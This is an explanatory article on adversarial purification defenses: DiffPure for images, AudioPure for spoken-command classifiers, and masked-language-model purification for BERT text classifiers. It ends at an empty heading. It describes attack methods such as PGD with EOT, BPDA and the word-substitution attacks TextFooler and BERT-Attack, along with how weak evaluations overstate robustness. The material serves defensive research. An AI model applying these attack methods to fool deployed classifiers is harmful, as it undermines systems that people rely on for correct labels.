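# Adversarial purification for audio and text models: AudioPure and masked-language-model purification

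## Background: cleaning an input before the model sees it

Adversarial purification defends machine-learning classifiers against inputs that an attacker has tampered with. A generative model rewrites every input, tampered or not, and the classifier works on the rewritten version. Ideally, the rewriting preserves the content and removes the attacker's changes. Researchers developed the method for images, and two later papers extended it to audio, with a defense called AudioPure, and to text, with masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words from their context.

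### Adversarial examples in sound and text

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made small, deliberate changes so that a model misclassifies it while a person notices little or nothing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) define it by two conditions in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. For an input $x$ with true label $y$, the changed input $x'$ must be close to $x$ under some measure of distance, and the classifier $f$ must misclassify it, so $f(x') \neq y$.

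A computer stores a recording of a spoken digit as a long row of numbers, usually scaled to run from −1 to 1. An attacker who changes each number slightly adds a faint signal to the speech. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested such an attack in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, the paper that introduced AudioPure. The classifier they attacked labeled 100% of their clean test recordings correctly, but its accuracy fell to 1% when the attack could change each number by at most 0.002.

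People mostly do not hear the changes an attack makes to a recording. *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) describes an early attack on one-second spoken commands that altered only the lowest-order bits of a recording to change a model's label, for example from "yes" to "no". The attack produced the chosen wrong label 87% of the time. When 23 listeners labeled 1,500 of the successful clips, they gave the original word for 89% of them and the attacker's word for 0.6%. They reported some other word for the rest, so the noise sometimes affected what people heard.

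The equivalent attack on text swaps a few words for synonyms. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a film review that reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" changes the classifier's label. The paper's program, TextFooler, deletes each word in turn to find which ones affect the classifier's score most. It then tries up to 50 synonyms for each influential word, discarding any that change the part of speech or shift the sentence's measured meaning too far. Against a classifier built on the language model BERT, TextFooler cut accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about one word in six. Human judges gave the original and altered reviews the same label 92% of the time, so the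 meaning may have changed in some of the remaining cases.

The attack on the spoken digits was white-box, meaning the attacker had full access to the model's parameters and gradients. The other two were black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs. In either setting, the usual score for a defense is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The text papers call this after-attack accuracy.

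### Retraining the classifier or cleaning the input

The standard defense, adversarial training, changes the classifier itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between two optimizations:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $L$ is the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse), and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner part finds the most damaging change $\delta$ for each training example. The outer part adjusts the classifier until even that change does little harm. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their best network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks.

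Adversarial training requires fixing the set $S$ before training begins, and the network can be much less accurate against attacks outside that set. In a comparison that Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) compiled from earlier work for *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, a network trained on attacks that limit the change to each pixel was 49.0% accurate against attacks of that type. It was 19.2% accurate when the limit applied to the overall size of the change, and 4.8% accurate against an attack that shifts pixels instead of recoloring them. Retraining also takes a lot of computation because the program must generate new attacks throughout.

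Purification leaves the classifier unchanged. Training the generative model uses only ordinary inputs, not attacks or the classifier it will protect, so the same purifier can be placed in front of many classifiers and does not assume a particular attack. However, purification adds computation each time the system is used, because every input has to go through the generative model first.

### DiffPure: add noise, then remove it

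Both AudioPure and the text defense start from DiffPure, the image purifier that Nie and colleagues introduced. DiffPure uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove Gaussian noise step by step. Such a model normally generates a new image from pure noise. DiffPure instead adds a moderate amount of noise to the suspect input, then uses the model to denoise the result.

The noising needs one line of arithmetic:

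$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;z$$

- $x$ is the input, which may or may not be adversarial, and $x_t$ is the same input after $t$ noising steps.
- $z$ is fresh random noise, with one independent draw from the standard Gaussian distribution for every pixel (or every number in a recording).
- $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the mix. Each step $s$ has a small noise variance $\beta_s$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $(1-\beta_s)$ over the first $t$ steps. It starts at 1, where the input is untouched, and shrinks toward 0.

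Wu and colleagues trained one of their audio models with 200 steps in which $\beta$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Under that schedule, three steps give $\bar\alpha_3 = 0.9994$, so the input keeps 99.97% of its strength and gains noise with a standard deviation of about 0.024. After fifty steps, the input is scaled to 94% of its original strength and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.35.

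The input is then denoised in steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current version and removes part of it, and the sampler adds a little new randomness before the next step. After as many denoising steps as there were noising steps, the result goes to the classifier. This run covers only the last part of the process the model would use to generate an image from pure noise. The main setting a defender has to choose is the number of purification steps, meaning how many steps of noising, and then of denoising, an input goes through. Wu and colleagues write it as $n^*$, while Nie and colleagues express it as a fraction $t^*$ of the full noising schedule.

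Nie and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for why this can remove an attack. They prove that as noise accumulates, the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and adversarial images, a standard measure of how much they differ, steadily decreases. With enough noise the two distributions are nearly indistinguishable, but the content of the image is also lost. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original by the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with $t^*$. This bound is smallest at $t^*=0$, where no purification happens, so it accounts for the damage noise does but not its benefit. Only experiments can show whether a moderate amount of noise removes more harm than it causes.

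In experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as $t^*$ rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell, because too little noise left the attack in place and too much erased the content. The best $t^*$ depended on the attack. It was 0.075 when the attacker had a limit on the change to each pixel, 0.1 when the limit was on the overall change, and 0.15 for the attack that shifts pixels. A defender who does not know the attack in advance has to guess the setting, although all three values are small.

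At $t^*=0.1$, with an attacker able to change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, DiffPure kept 89.02% accuracy on clean images and 70.64% under attack. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, kept 65.24% under attack. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection of photographs, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier kept 40.93% under attack, compared with 37.89% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50. Nie and colleagues measured accuracy under attack on only 512 images per dataset because attacking the full defense took so much computation.

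### Testing against an attacker who knows about the purifier

Those figures are only as reliable as the attack used to measure them. It is easy to show a purifier stopping most adversarial examples built against the bare classifier, but a real attacker may know about the purifier and plan around it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense and targets the whole defended system. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defenses from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been tested with some adaptive attack, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one without exotic tools. The original tests had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without reworking it for the new one.

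The basic white-box tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker which way to push each number in the input to make the prediction worse. In the version that limits each number separately, Mądry and colleagues repeat the update

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x^k+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of a step and $\Pi$ (the projection) pulls the result back whenever it strays beyond the permitted distance from the original.

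For PGD to attack a purified system, the gradient has to pass through the purifier as well as the model. But a diffusion purifier draws new noise on every run, so the same input gives a different gradient each time. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages gradients over many independent runs to estimate the direction that works against the defense on average. Nie and colleagues averaged over 20 runs.

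The other obstacle is memory, because ordinary gradient computation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step and so needs more memory as the number of steps grows. The adjoint method avoids this by treating the denoising run as a differential equation and solving a companion equation from the purified output back to the noised input. The solver recomputes the intermediate states while it computes the gradient, so memory use stays constant regardless of the number of steps. Numerical error in the solver makes the gradient less accurate.

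Earlier work mostly tested purifiers with a shortcut called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). The attacker runs the purifier normally in the forward direction but computes the gradient through a simpler stand-in, often the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Nie and colleagues report results for BPDA with EOT and for AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, which they ran with full gradients from the adjoint method. With the same classifier, noise level and limit on perturbation size, robust accuracy was 81.40% under BPDA with EOT and 70.64% under AutoAttack. The choice of attack therefore changed the measured robustness by nearly eleven points, and a better attack could lower it further.

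### How a weak defense can look strong

A gradient attack can fail because the defense is sound or because the gradients are useless. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven appeared strong because their gradients were bad. They broke six of these completely and one partially. The seven included two early purifiers. The attack on one of them, which used an image model that predicts pixels one at a time, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%.

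BPDA is designed for defenses that contain an operation with no usable derivative. Diffusion purifiers can hinder gradient-based attacks in two other ways. Their randomness makes any single gradient a noisy estimate, so an attacker who averages too few runs makes little progress. The chain rule also multiplies one factor per denoising step, so the gradient can vanish or explode over a long run. In both cases, the measured robust accuracy is high even though a better attack could still find inputs that fool the model.

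When Nie and colleagues replaced DiffPure's random denoising run with a deterministic one, robust accuracy dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy stayed about the same. They take this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. They may be right, but a similar gap would also appear if the randomness had mainly weakened the attack, and this comparison alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

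Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of a flawed test: a single large gradient step beats many small ones, black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient missed. The attack's success rate should also rise as the allowed change to the input grows, and reach 100% when there is no limit. These checks can expose a flawed test, but a test can pass them and still be flawed. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about defenses that inject random noise, as diffusion purifiers do. Image purifiers have since faced stronger attacks, including *DiffAttack* (2023), which targets these difficulties with randomness, memory and gradients.

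### What changes outside images

Most of this also applies to sound, with some complications. An audio classifier may take the raw waveform or a spectrogram, a two-dimensional chart of how much energy each frequency carries at each moment. A spectrogram resembles a picture, but running an image purifier on it directly is difficult because recordings vary in length, while DiffPure's diffusion model accepts only a fixed width and height. Converting the waveform to a spectrogram also discards information. Wu and colleagues therefore had to choose whether to clean the waveform or the spectrogram when they built AudioPure, which puts a diffusion model in front of a speech-command classifier.

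Gradients can be computed through the conversion from waveform to spectrogram, so testers can use gradient-based attacks. Alzantot and colleagues had treated the stage that computes audio features as non-differentiable, so they used a genetic algorithm, a form of guided trial and error. Wu and colleagues treat the conversion as a differentiable function. An attacker can then run projected gradient descent (PGD) back to the waveform, using expectation over transformation (EOT) and the adjoint method to get gradients through the purifier.

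The first step of this scheme, adding a small amount of Gaussian noise, doesn't work on text because words are discrete and can't be shifted by a small numerical amount. In *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Song and Qiu (2022) use masking in place of noise. They hide words or insert blanks, and a masked language model fills the gaps.

The attacker faces the same obstacle. A model turns words into lists of numbers internally, and one can compute gradients there, but a small step along the gradient generally lands on a point that corresponds to no word. Attacks on text therefore search over word substitutions. With 50 candidate synonyms for each of ten words, a single sentence has about $10^{17}$ versions, too many to try them all. Robust accuracy for a text defense therefore depends heavily on how the search selects words and how many replacements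 it may try at each position.

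## AudioPure: a diffusion model in front of a speech-command classifier

AudioPure cleans the waveform before the system computes a spectrogram. A one-second recording of a spoken digit is 16,000 numbers. AudioPure adds noise to them for $n^*$ steps, then uses a diffusion model to remove noise for $n^*$ steps. The system converts the cleaned waveform to a Mel spectrogram, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does, and a classifier labels it. For their main experiments, Wu and colleagues used a published version of the audio generator *DiffWave* (Kong, Ping and colleagues, 2020), so they did not have to train a purifier.

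### Inside the purifier

Kong and colleagues trained this version of DiffWave on 31,158 recordings of the digits zero to nine by 2,032 speakers. The training program repeatedly picks a clean recording and a step $n$ between 1 and $N=200$, mixes in the amount of Gaussian noise that belongs to that step, and adjusts a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise. Denoising uses the prediction to move back one step at a time:

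$$x_{n-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_n}}\left(x_n-\frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_n,n)\right)+\sqrt{\tilde\beta_n}\;z$$

The bracketed term subtracts part of the predicted noise, and the factor in front restores the volume. The last term adds a little fresh noise $z$ with variance $\tilde\beta_n$.

Earlier work suggested that DiffWave could clean up recordings, even though the only noise in its training was Gaussian. Kong and colleagues mixed sounds such as a running tap into test clips, started the denoising at step 25 and published the results as audio demonstrations.

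AudioPure adds noise for three diffusion steps by default ($n^*=3$). DiffWave's noise variance $\beta_n$ rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over its full schedule, so the first three steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0245. This is about twelve times the attack limit in the main tests, where the attacker can change each waveform value by at most 0.002.

### Two corrections to DiffPure's equations

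Wu and colleagues began with DiffPure's equations, which treat noising and denoising as a continuous process. The output was still noisy enough to lower the classifier's accuracy, and they traced the problem to two mismatches with DiffWave.

One was the amount of fresh noise in each denoising step. DiffPure's equations use the variance $\beta_n$, while DiffWave uses the smaller

$$\tilde\beta_n=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{n-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,\beta_n$$

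AudioPure uses $\tilde\beta_n$ as the variance of each reverse step, while DiffPure uses the larger $\beta_n$. With DiffWave, the larger value leaves audible noise, although earlier work on images had found that either choice gives similar results. At step 3, $\beta_3$ is 0.0003 and $\tilde\beta_3$ is about 0.00015, so DiffPure's version adds about twice as much variance as it should.

The other mismatch was in the noise schedule. DiffPure replaces the list of $\beta_n$ values with a smooth curve and computes $\bar\alpha$ from an integral. This approximation is poor when the model has only 200 steps, and worst near the start of the schedule, where AudioPure operates. With the standard conversion to continuous time, the integral gives a noise variance of about 0.00075 after three steps, a quarter more than the 0.0006 from DiffWave's list. The network would then be removing noise at a different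 level from the one it was trained on for that step. Wu and colleagues used the original list instead, which also made the gradients for their attack more accurate.

### Results on spoken digits

The main tests used a ResNeXt classifier, a type of convolutional network developed for images. In these tests, an $L_\infty$ attack could change each number by at most 0.002, while an $L_2$ attack could make any change whose overall size was at most 0.253. Changing all 16,000 numbers by 0.002 gives an overall size of almost exactly 0.253, so the $L_2$ attacker can make every change the $L_\infty$ attacker can, as well as others. The table gives the percentage of clips the system labeled correctly, and the column headings give the number of projected gradient descent (PGD) steps.

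| Defense | Clean | $L_\infty$, 10 steps | $L_\infty$, 100 steps | $L_2$, 10 steps | $L_2$, 100 steps | FAKEBOB (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 21 |
| Low-pass filter | 100 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 86 | 71 | 73 | 65 | 92 |
| AudioPure | 97 | 89 | 84 | 89 | 84 | 86 |

Besides the low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, Wu and colleagues tried a band-pass filter, two kinds of smoothing and downsampling. With all of them, accuracy fell to 1% under the 100-step $L_\infty$ attack and 0% under the 100-step $L_2$ attack. AudioPure lowered clean accuracy by three points, but its accuracy was 84% under both attacks. Adversarial training reached 71% under $L_\infty$ and 65% under $L_2$. It had trained only on ten-step $L_\infty$ attacks, which helps explain why it did worse under $L_2$.

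AudioPure was less accurate than adversarial training under the FAKEBOB attack, at 86% compared with 92%. FAKEBOB is a black-box attack that estimates a gradient by sending many slightly altered copies of a recording to the system and comparing the output scores. It could send 40,000 queries per recording, in 200 rounds of 200 copies each. About half of the six-point gap comes from AudioPure's lower clean accuracy. FAKEBOB also reduced AudioPure's accuracy more than white-box PGD did with 10, 20 or 30 steps, all of which left it at 89%. PGD was stronger only at 50 steps, by one point. An attacker with full access should do much better than one who sees only scores, so this result is a mild form of one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list.

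Wu and colleagues give these scores as whole percentages and do not state how many clips they tested, so differences of a point or two mean little. For example, AudioPure's accuracy under $L_2$ attack rose from 83% at 30 attack steps to 85% at 50, although a longer attack should not raise accuracy.

They also compared AudioPure with other ways of cleaning the input. A Conv-TasNet network, trained to turn attacked recordings back into clean ones, left the system with 98% clean accuracy but only 1% under a 70-step attack. Further training on attacks against the whole system raised that to 41% but lowered clean accuracy by eight points. A purifier built on a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of generator, recovered only 8% of clean clips. Removing noise is evidently not enough, since Conv-TasNet also does that. Unlike Conv-TasNet, AudioPure adds random noise first and uses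 a model of ordinary speech, but these tests do not show how much each contributes.

AudioPure also worked with other classifiers. Under a 70-step $L_\infty$ attack, three more spectrogram classifiers had between 79% and 85% accuracy with AudioPure. M5, a network that takes the raw waveform, had 70% accuracy, compared with 12% without the purifier.

### The attack behind the numbers

The white-box attacker in these tests knows about the purifier and computes gradients through all of it, using the adjoint method for the denoising steps. The noising step is easier to differentiate because it only scales the input by a constant and adds noise that does not depend on the input.

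To check whether the attack was strong enough, Wu and colleagues ran PGD for up to 150 steps and found that robust accuracy stopped falling after about 70. They also raised the number of random runs in expectation over transformation (EOT) and saw almost no change.

This is a more serious test than many defenses get, and gradients are less likely to vanish or explode over three denoising steps than over the long runs of image purifiers. But a plateau shows only that this particular attack has stopped improving. If the adjoint gradients are slightly wrong, more steps and more averaging will not correct them. *DiffBreak*, a later study of diffusion purifiers, attributes much of the purifiers' reported robustness to flawed gradient calculations.

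Wu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who can see the defended system's output scores but doesn't know which defense it uses. This attacker trains a copy of the classifier on those scores, attacks the copy and sends the resulting recordings to the real system. With $n^*=5$, the defended system's accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%. The undefended classifier still got 58% of the same recordings right, so the attacks were not especially strong.

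### Choosing the number of steps

More noise should hide a larger attack, but it also hides more of the speech. Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off with ten-step $L_\infty$ attacks of four sizes. Each entry is the percentage of clips that the system still labeled correctly.

| Largest change per number | $n^*=0$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 77 | 67 |
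| 0.004 | 0 | 76 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 74 | 66 |
| 0.008 | 0 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 69 | 57 | 63 |

A single step worked best when the attacker could change each number by at most 0.002, scoring five points higher than the default. Its accuracy fell to 27% when the limit was raised to 0.008. Three steps were slightly less accurate against the smallest attack but much more accurate against larger ones. With ten steps, accuracy hardly depended on the size of the attack, which suggests that the purifier itself was damaging about a third of the clips.

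A separate test with $n^*=5$ allowed more noise. Accuracy was 82% at a limit of 0.01, 42% at 0.03 and zero at 0.05. Accuracy should fall to zero like this in a reliable test. The noise at 0.03 is plainly visible in a plot of the waveform, so an attack of that size would no longer be subtle.

### Cleaning the spectrogram instead

To test whether it mattered that AudioPure purifies the waveform rather than the spectrogram, Wu and colleagues built a second purifier, DiffSpec. It is an image diffusion model trained on Mel spectrograms of the same digits, and it runs after the waveform has been converted to a spectrogram. It has the same 200 steps and noise schedule as DiffWave.

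DiffSpec was more accurate than the waveform purifier on clean clips (99% versus 97%) and under a ten-step $L_\infty$ attack (92% versus 89%), but its accuracy fell to 71% after 100 steps. Under $L_2$ attacks, it fell from 74% at ten steps to 49% at 100, while the waveform purifier still had 84%. Testing only with the ten-step $L_\infty$ attack would therefore have favored the weaker defense.

Wu and colleagues suggest that spectrograms are poorly suited to purification because converting the audio has already discarded information. That is plausible, but the comparison changes the diffusion model as well as the representation. DiffWave was an already trained audio generator, while they trained DiffSpec, an image model, from scratch for this purpose.

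### A second dataset, and the running time

The digit clips all last one second, whereas the Qualcomm Keyword Speech Dataset has 4,270 recordings of four keywords, lasting between 0.48 and 1.92 seconds. Wu and colleagues trained DiffWave further on these recordings and set $n^*$ to 2. With purification, accuracy was 91% on clean recordings and 61% under a ten-step $L_\infty$ attack with the usual limit of 0.002, compared with 100% and 0% for the undefended classifier.

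These results, against a short attack, are much weaker than those on the digits. The test set had only 100 recordings, so sampling error could move the 61% by about ten points either way. DiffWave's original training had also covered the ten digits used in the main tests, and a purifier may well do worse on words that its training covered less well.

Purification took most of the running time. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, the system processed a one-second clip in about 0.10 seconds without the purifier, 0.55 seconds with one purification step, 1.02 seconds with three, and 2.68 seconds with ten. At the default of three steps, it runs at roughly the speed of live speech.

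### A guarantee from randomized smoothing

Every figure so far depends on the attack. Certified robustness doesn't, because it guarantees that no change up to a given size can alter the prediction. Wu and colleagues obtained such guarantees with randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability at least $p>1/2$, no change with an $L_2$ size below

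$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can overturn it. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The true $p$ is unknown, so the method estimates a lower limit for it from samples, and the guarantee holds at a chosen level of statistical confidence.

An ordinary classifier does badly on such noisy copies, and a diffusion model can clean them first. Wu and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies per recording, which makes step-by-step denoising far too slow. They had DiffWave predict all the noise at once and subtracted it in a single step:

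$$\hat x_0=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}}\Big(x_n-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_n,n)\Big)$$

The table gives the percentage of recordings that each system labeled correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated size, for $\sigma=0.5$.

| Classifier inside the smoothing | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on noisy clips | 49 | 39 | 33 | 14 | 3 |
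| Ordinary, with DiffWave in front | 45 | 40 | 35 | 21 | 13 |

When no guarantee was required, DiffWave classified 45% of recordings correctly, compared with 49% for training on noisy clips. DiffWave did better when the guarantee had to cover perturbations of size 0.25 or more, leading by one percentage point at 0.25 and by ten at 1.5. With $\sigma=1.0$ it led throughout, but it classified only 27% of recordings correctly even when no guarantee was required.

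A guarantee of size 0.25 covers almost the whole range of the $L_2$ attacks in the main tests. Certified accuracy at that size is 40%, compared with 84% accuracy under actual attack. But the certified system uses far more noise than the attacked one, a single denoising step and a vote over 100,000 copies. The guarantee therefore does not apply to AudioPure in its normal configuration, and the gap does not prove that the attack was weak.

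The appendix contains a slip in the formula that matches the smoothing noise to a DiffWave step. For noise of the form $x+\sigma z$, the correct step satisfies $(1-\bar\alpha_n)/\bar\alpha_n=\sigma^2$, but the appendix prints $\sigma$ on the right-hand side. The two agree when $\sigma=1$. When $\sigma=0.5$, the correct formula gives about step 66 and the printed one about step 89. If the experiments used the printed version, DiffWave may have run at a step meant for more noise than the input contained, which could have lowered accuracy. The guarantee would still hold, because randomized smoothing works with any classifier as long as $R$ is computed from the noise actually added.

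### Why the theorem gives no such guarantee

Wu and colleagues also restate DiffPure's theorem that noising brings clean and adversarial inputs closer together. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the two distributions after noising to time $t$, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)=-\tfrac12\,\beta(t)\,D_F(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\le 0$$

where $D_F$, the Fisher divergence, measures how differently the two log-densities slope. It is never negative, so the KL divergence cannot grow.

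The theorem gives the direction of the change but not how much difference is left after three steps, which can be calculated for a single recording. Suppose the attack changes every number by 0.002, giving it an overall size of 0.253. Along the attack's direction, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.0245, so the clean and attacked versions are still about ten standard deviations apart after noising. The noise is much larger than the attack in any one number, but the attack, unlike the noise, is coordinated across all 16,000 numbers. Reducing the gap to one standard deviation would take about 35 steps, and accuracy had already dropped to 67% at ten steps.

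So at $n^*=3$ most of the protection must come from the denoising, in which the network moves the recording back toward ordinary speech. The theorem covers only the noising, so it doesn't rule out patterns that survive the denoising and still mislead the classifier. An attacker who optimizes through the purifier is searching for such patterns.

### Later audio purifiers

Later work has applied purification to longer recordings and other tasks, with similar difficulties in testing. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WavePurifier*, cleaned spectrograms of five-second sentences, using 56 steps for frequencies below 2 kHz and 40 above. After cleaning, at least 98% of attacked recordings had a character error rate below 25%, but none of the attacks targeted the purifier, because computing gradients through it exhausted their graphics card's memory. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026),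 in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, used neural codecs, which compress sound by rounding it to entries in learned codebooks. One codec cut the word error rate of the speech recognizer Whisper from 38% to 9% when the attack ignored the codec. An attack that replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation largely removed the advantage of medium compression. In deepfake detection, cleaning can also erase the faint traces of synthesis that a detector looks for. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that cleaning every clip of unattacked audio raised one detector's equal error rate, the point where it misses fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech, from 1.2% to 4.1%. Their system cleans each clip lightly and applies strong cleaning only if the detector's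 score shifts sharply, which kept the rate at 1.8%. With that detector, it flagged 93% of ordinary adversarial clips, but only a third of those from an attacker who knew about the check.

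## Text purification: masking words and letting a language model refill them

Li and colleagues tested their purifier, which masks words and has BERT refill them, mainly against TextFooler and BERT-Attack. Both are black-box attacks that use the system's scores to find damaging words.

### How the attacks find their words

TextFooler ranks each word by how far deleting it lowers the score for the correct label:

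$$I_i=F_y(X)-F_y(X_{\setminus i})$$

Here $F_y(X)$ is the classifier's score for the correct label $y$ on text $X$, and $X_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$. If deleting the word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the wrong label's score.

TextFooler then works down the list, skipping words such as "the" and "when". For each remaining word, it queries the classifier with every synonym that passes its checks on grammar and meaning. If any synonym changes the label, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the synonym that lowers the score most and moves to the next word. It tries at most $K$ replacements per word, so the number of queries grows with the length of the text rather than the number of possible combinations. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues needed an average of 357 queries for a news item of about 43 words and 1,134 for a film review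 of about 215.

BERT-Attack ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, and takes its replacements from BERT's $K$ most likely words at each position. It leaves the original word visible when choosing replacements, because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT could just as easily suggest "dog". In *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), the attack cut accuracy on film reviews from 90.9% to 11.4%, using 454 queries per review and changing 4.4% of the words. TextFooler cut it to 13.6% and changed 6.1%. Linyang Li and Xipeng Qiu, who both worked on BERT-Attack, later wrote the purification paper, which uses the same word-guessing ability for defense.

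### Mask, refill, classify, average

The purifier handles each input in four steps:

1. It makes $N=10$ copies of the text.
2. In each copy, it replaces randomly chosen words with blanks and inserts extra blanks at random places.
3. BERT fills in all the blanks.
4. The classifier computes label probabilities for each refilled copy, and the system averages them.

If $X'_i$ is the $i$th masked copy, $F_m$ the refiller and $F_c$ the classifier, the output is

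$$S(X)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{softmax}\big(F_c(F_m(X'_i))\big)$$

DiffPure denoises one copy of an image over many steps. Li and colleagues refill many copies once each, which takes less time.

In the full system, one BERT model does both jobs, with one output layer for labels and another for missing words. Its training combines three losses:

$$L(F_c(X),y)+L(F_c(X'),y)+L(F_m(X'),X)$$

The first two train the model to classify the original text and a masked version of it, and the third trains it to restore the masked words.

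Li and colleagues then add adversarial training on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. At each training step, they use the gradient to find a small shift in the masked text's embeddings that increases the losses, and the model learns to recover the original text despite the shift. These shifts don't correspond to real words, so the training doesn't require knowing the attacker's synonyms. But it retrains the classifier, which purification normally leaves unchanged, and they acknowledge that their method is not plug-and-play.

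### Accuracy with short and long candidate lists

The main tests used IMDB, a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative (220 words on average), and AG's News, a set of news items sorted into four topics (40 words on average). The table gives the percentage of texts that BERT classified correctly.

| Dataset and system | Clean | TextFooler, $K=12$ | BERT-Attack, $K=12$ | TextFooler, $K=50$ | BERT-Attack, $K=48$ |
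|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, undefended | 94.1 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| IMDB, purified | 93.0 | 81.5 | 76.7 | 51.0 | 44.5 |
| AG's News, undefended | 92.0 | 32.8 | 34.3 | 19.4 | 14.1 |
| AG's News, purified | 90.6 | 61.5 | 49.7 | 34.9 | 22.5 |

Purification reduced clean accuracy only slightly and helped in every test, but the longer candidate list removed much of the benefit. On IMDB with $K=50$, the purified system was only about six points ahead of FreeLB++, which uses adversarial training on embeddings and kept 45.3% accuracy without a purifier.

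Li and colleagues argue that long candidate lists damage the meaning of the text, which would make $K=12$ the fairer test. Their concern is reasonable, since the fiftieth-closest word is often a poor synonym. But Jin and colleagues chose 50 as TextFooler's normal setting, and their human judges usually gave the altered texts the original label, so the results at $K=50$ are hard to dismiss.

The defense was weaker on news than on film reviews. One likely reason is that the news items are shorter, and a 40-word item gives BERT less context for predicting the masked words.

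### What does the work

Li and colleagues tested parts of the system separately on 100 IMDB reviews, with $K=12$. All the purified systems in this table use both masking and inserted blanks.

| System | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 94 | 10 | 5 |
| Purification only, one refill | 87 | 20 | 13 |
| Purification only, ten refills | 94 | 72 | 60 |
| Joint training, one refill | 95 | 45 | 34 |
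| Joint training, ten refills | 95 | 76 | 67 |
| Joint and adversarial training, one refill | 93 | 63 | 52 |
| Joint and adversarial training, ten refills | 93 | 86 | 77 |

The test used only 100 reviews, so a gap of a few points could be chance, but the largest effects are clear. Purification with an ordinary BERT and classifier gave 72% accuracy under TextFooler, and the extra training raised that to 86%. With a single refill, purification alone gave only 20%, and leaving out the inserted blanks lowered that to 11%, about the same as no defense.

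Part of the gain from averaging ten refills probably arises because TextFooler stops as soon as one query returns the wrong label. With a single random refill, each query is a new random draw, so one unlucky refill among hundreds is enough for the attack to succeed. Averaging ten refills makes it less likely that unlucky refills produce a wrong label.

More copies did not help further. Li and colleagues suggest that averaging over more copies smooths the scores, which lets the attacker detect small differences between synonyms. If so, some of the protection comes from noise that misleads the search. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) gives a similar explanation for a classifier trained on randomly masked text that is not refilled. That classifier became more vulnerable as the number of masked copies increased from one.

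### Swapped words that survive refilling

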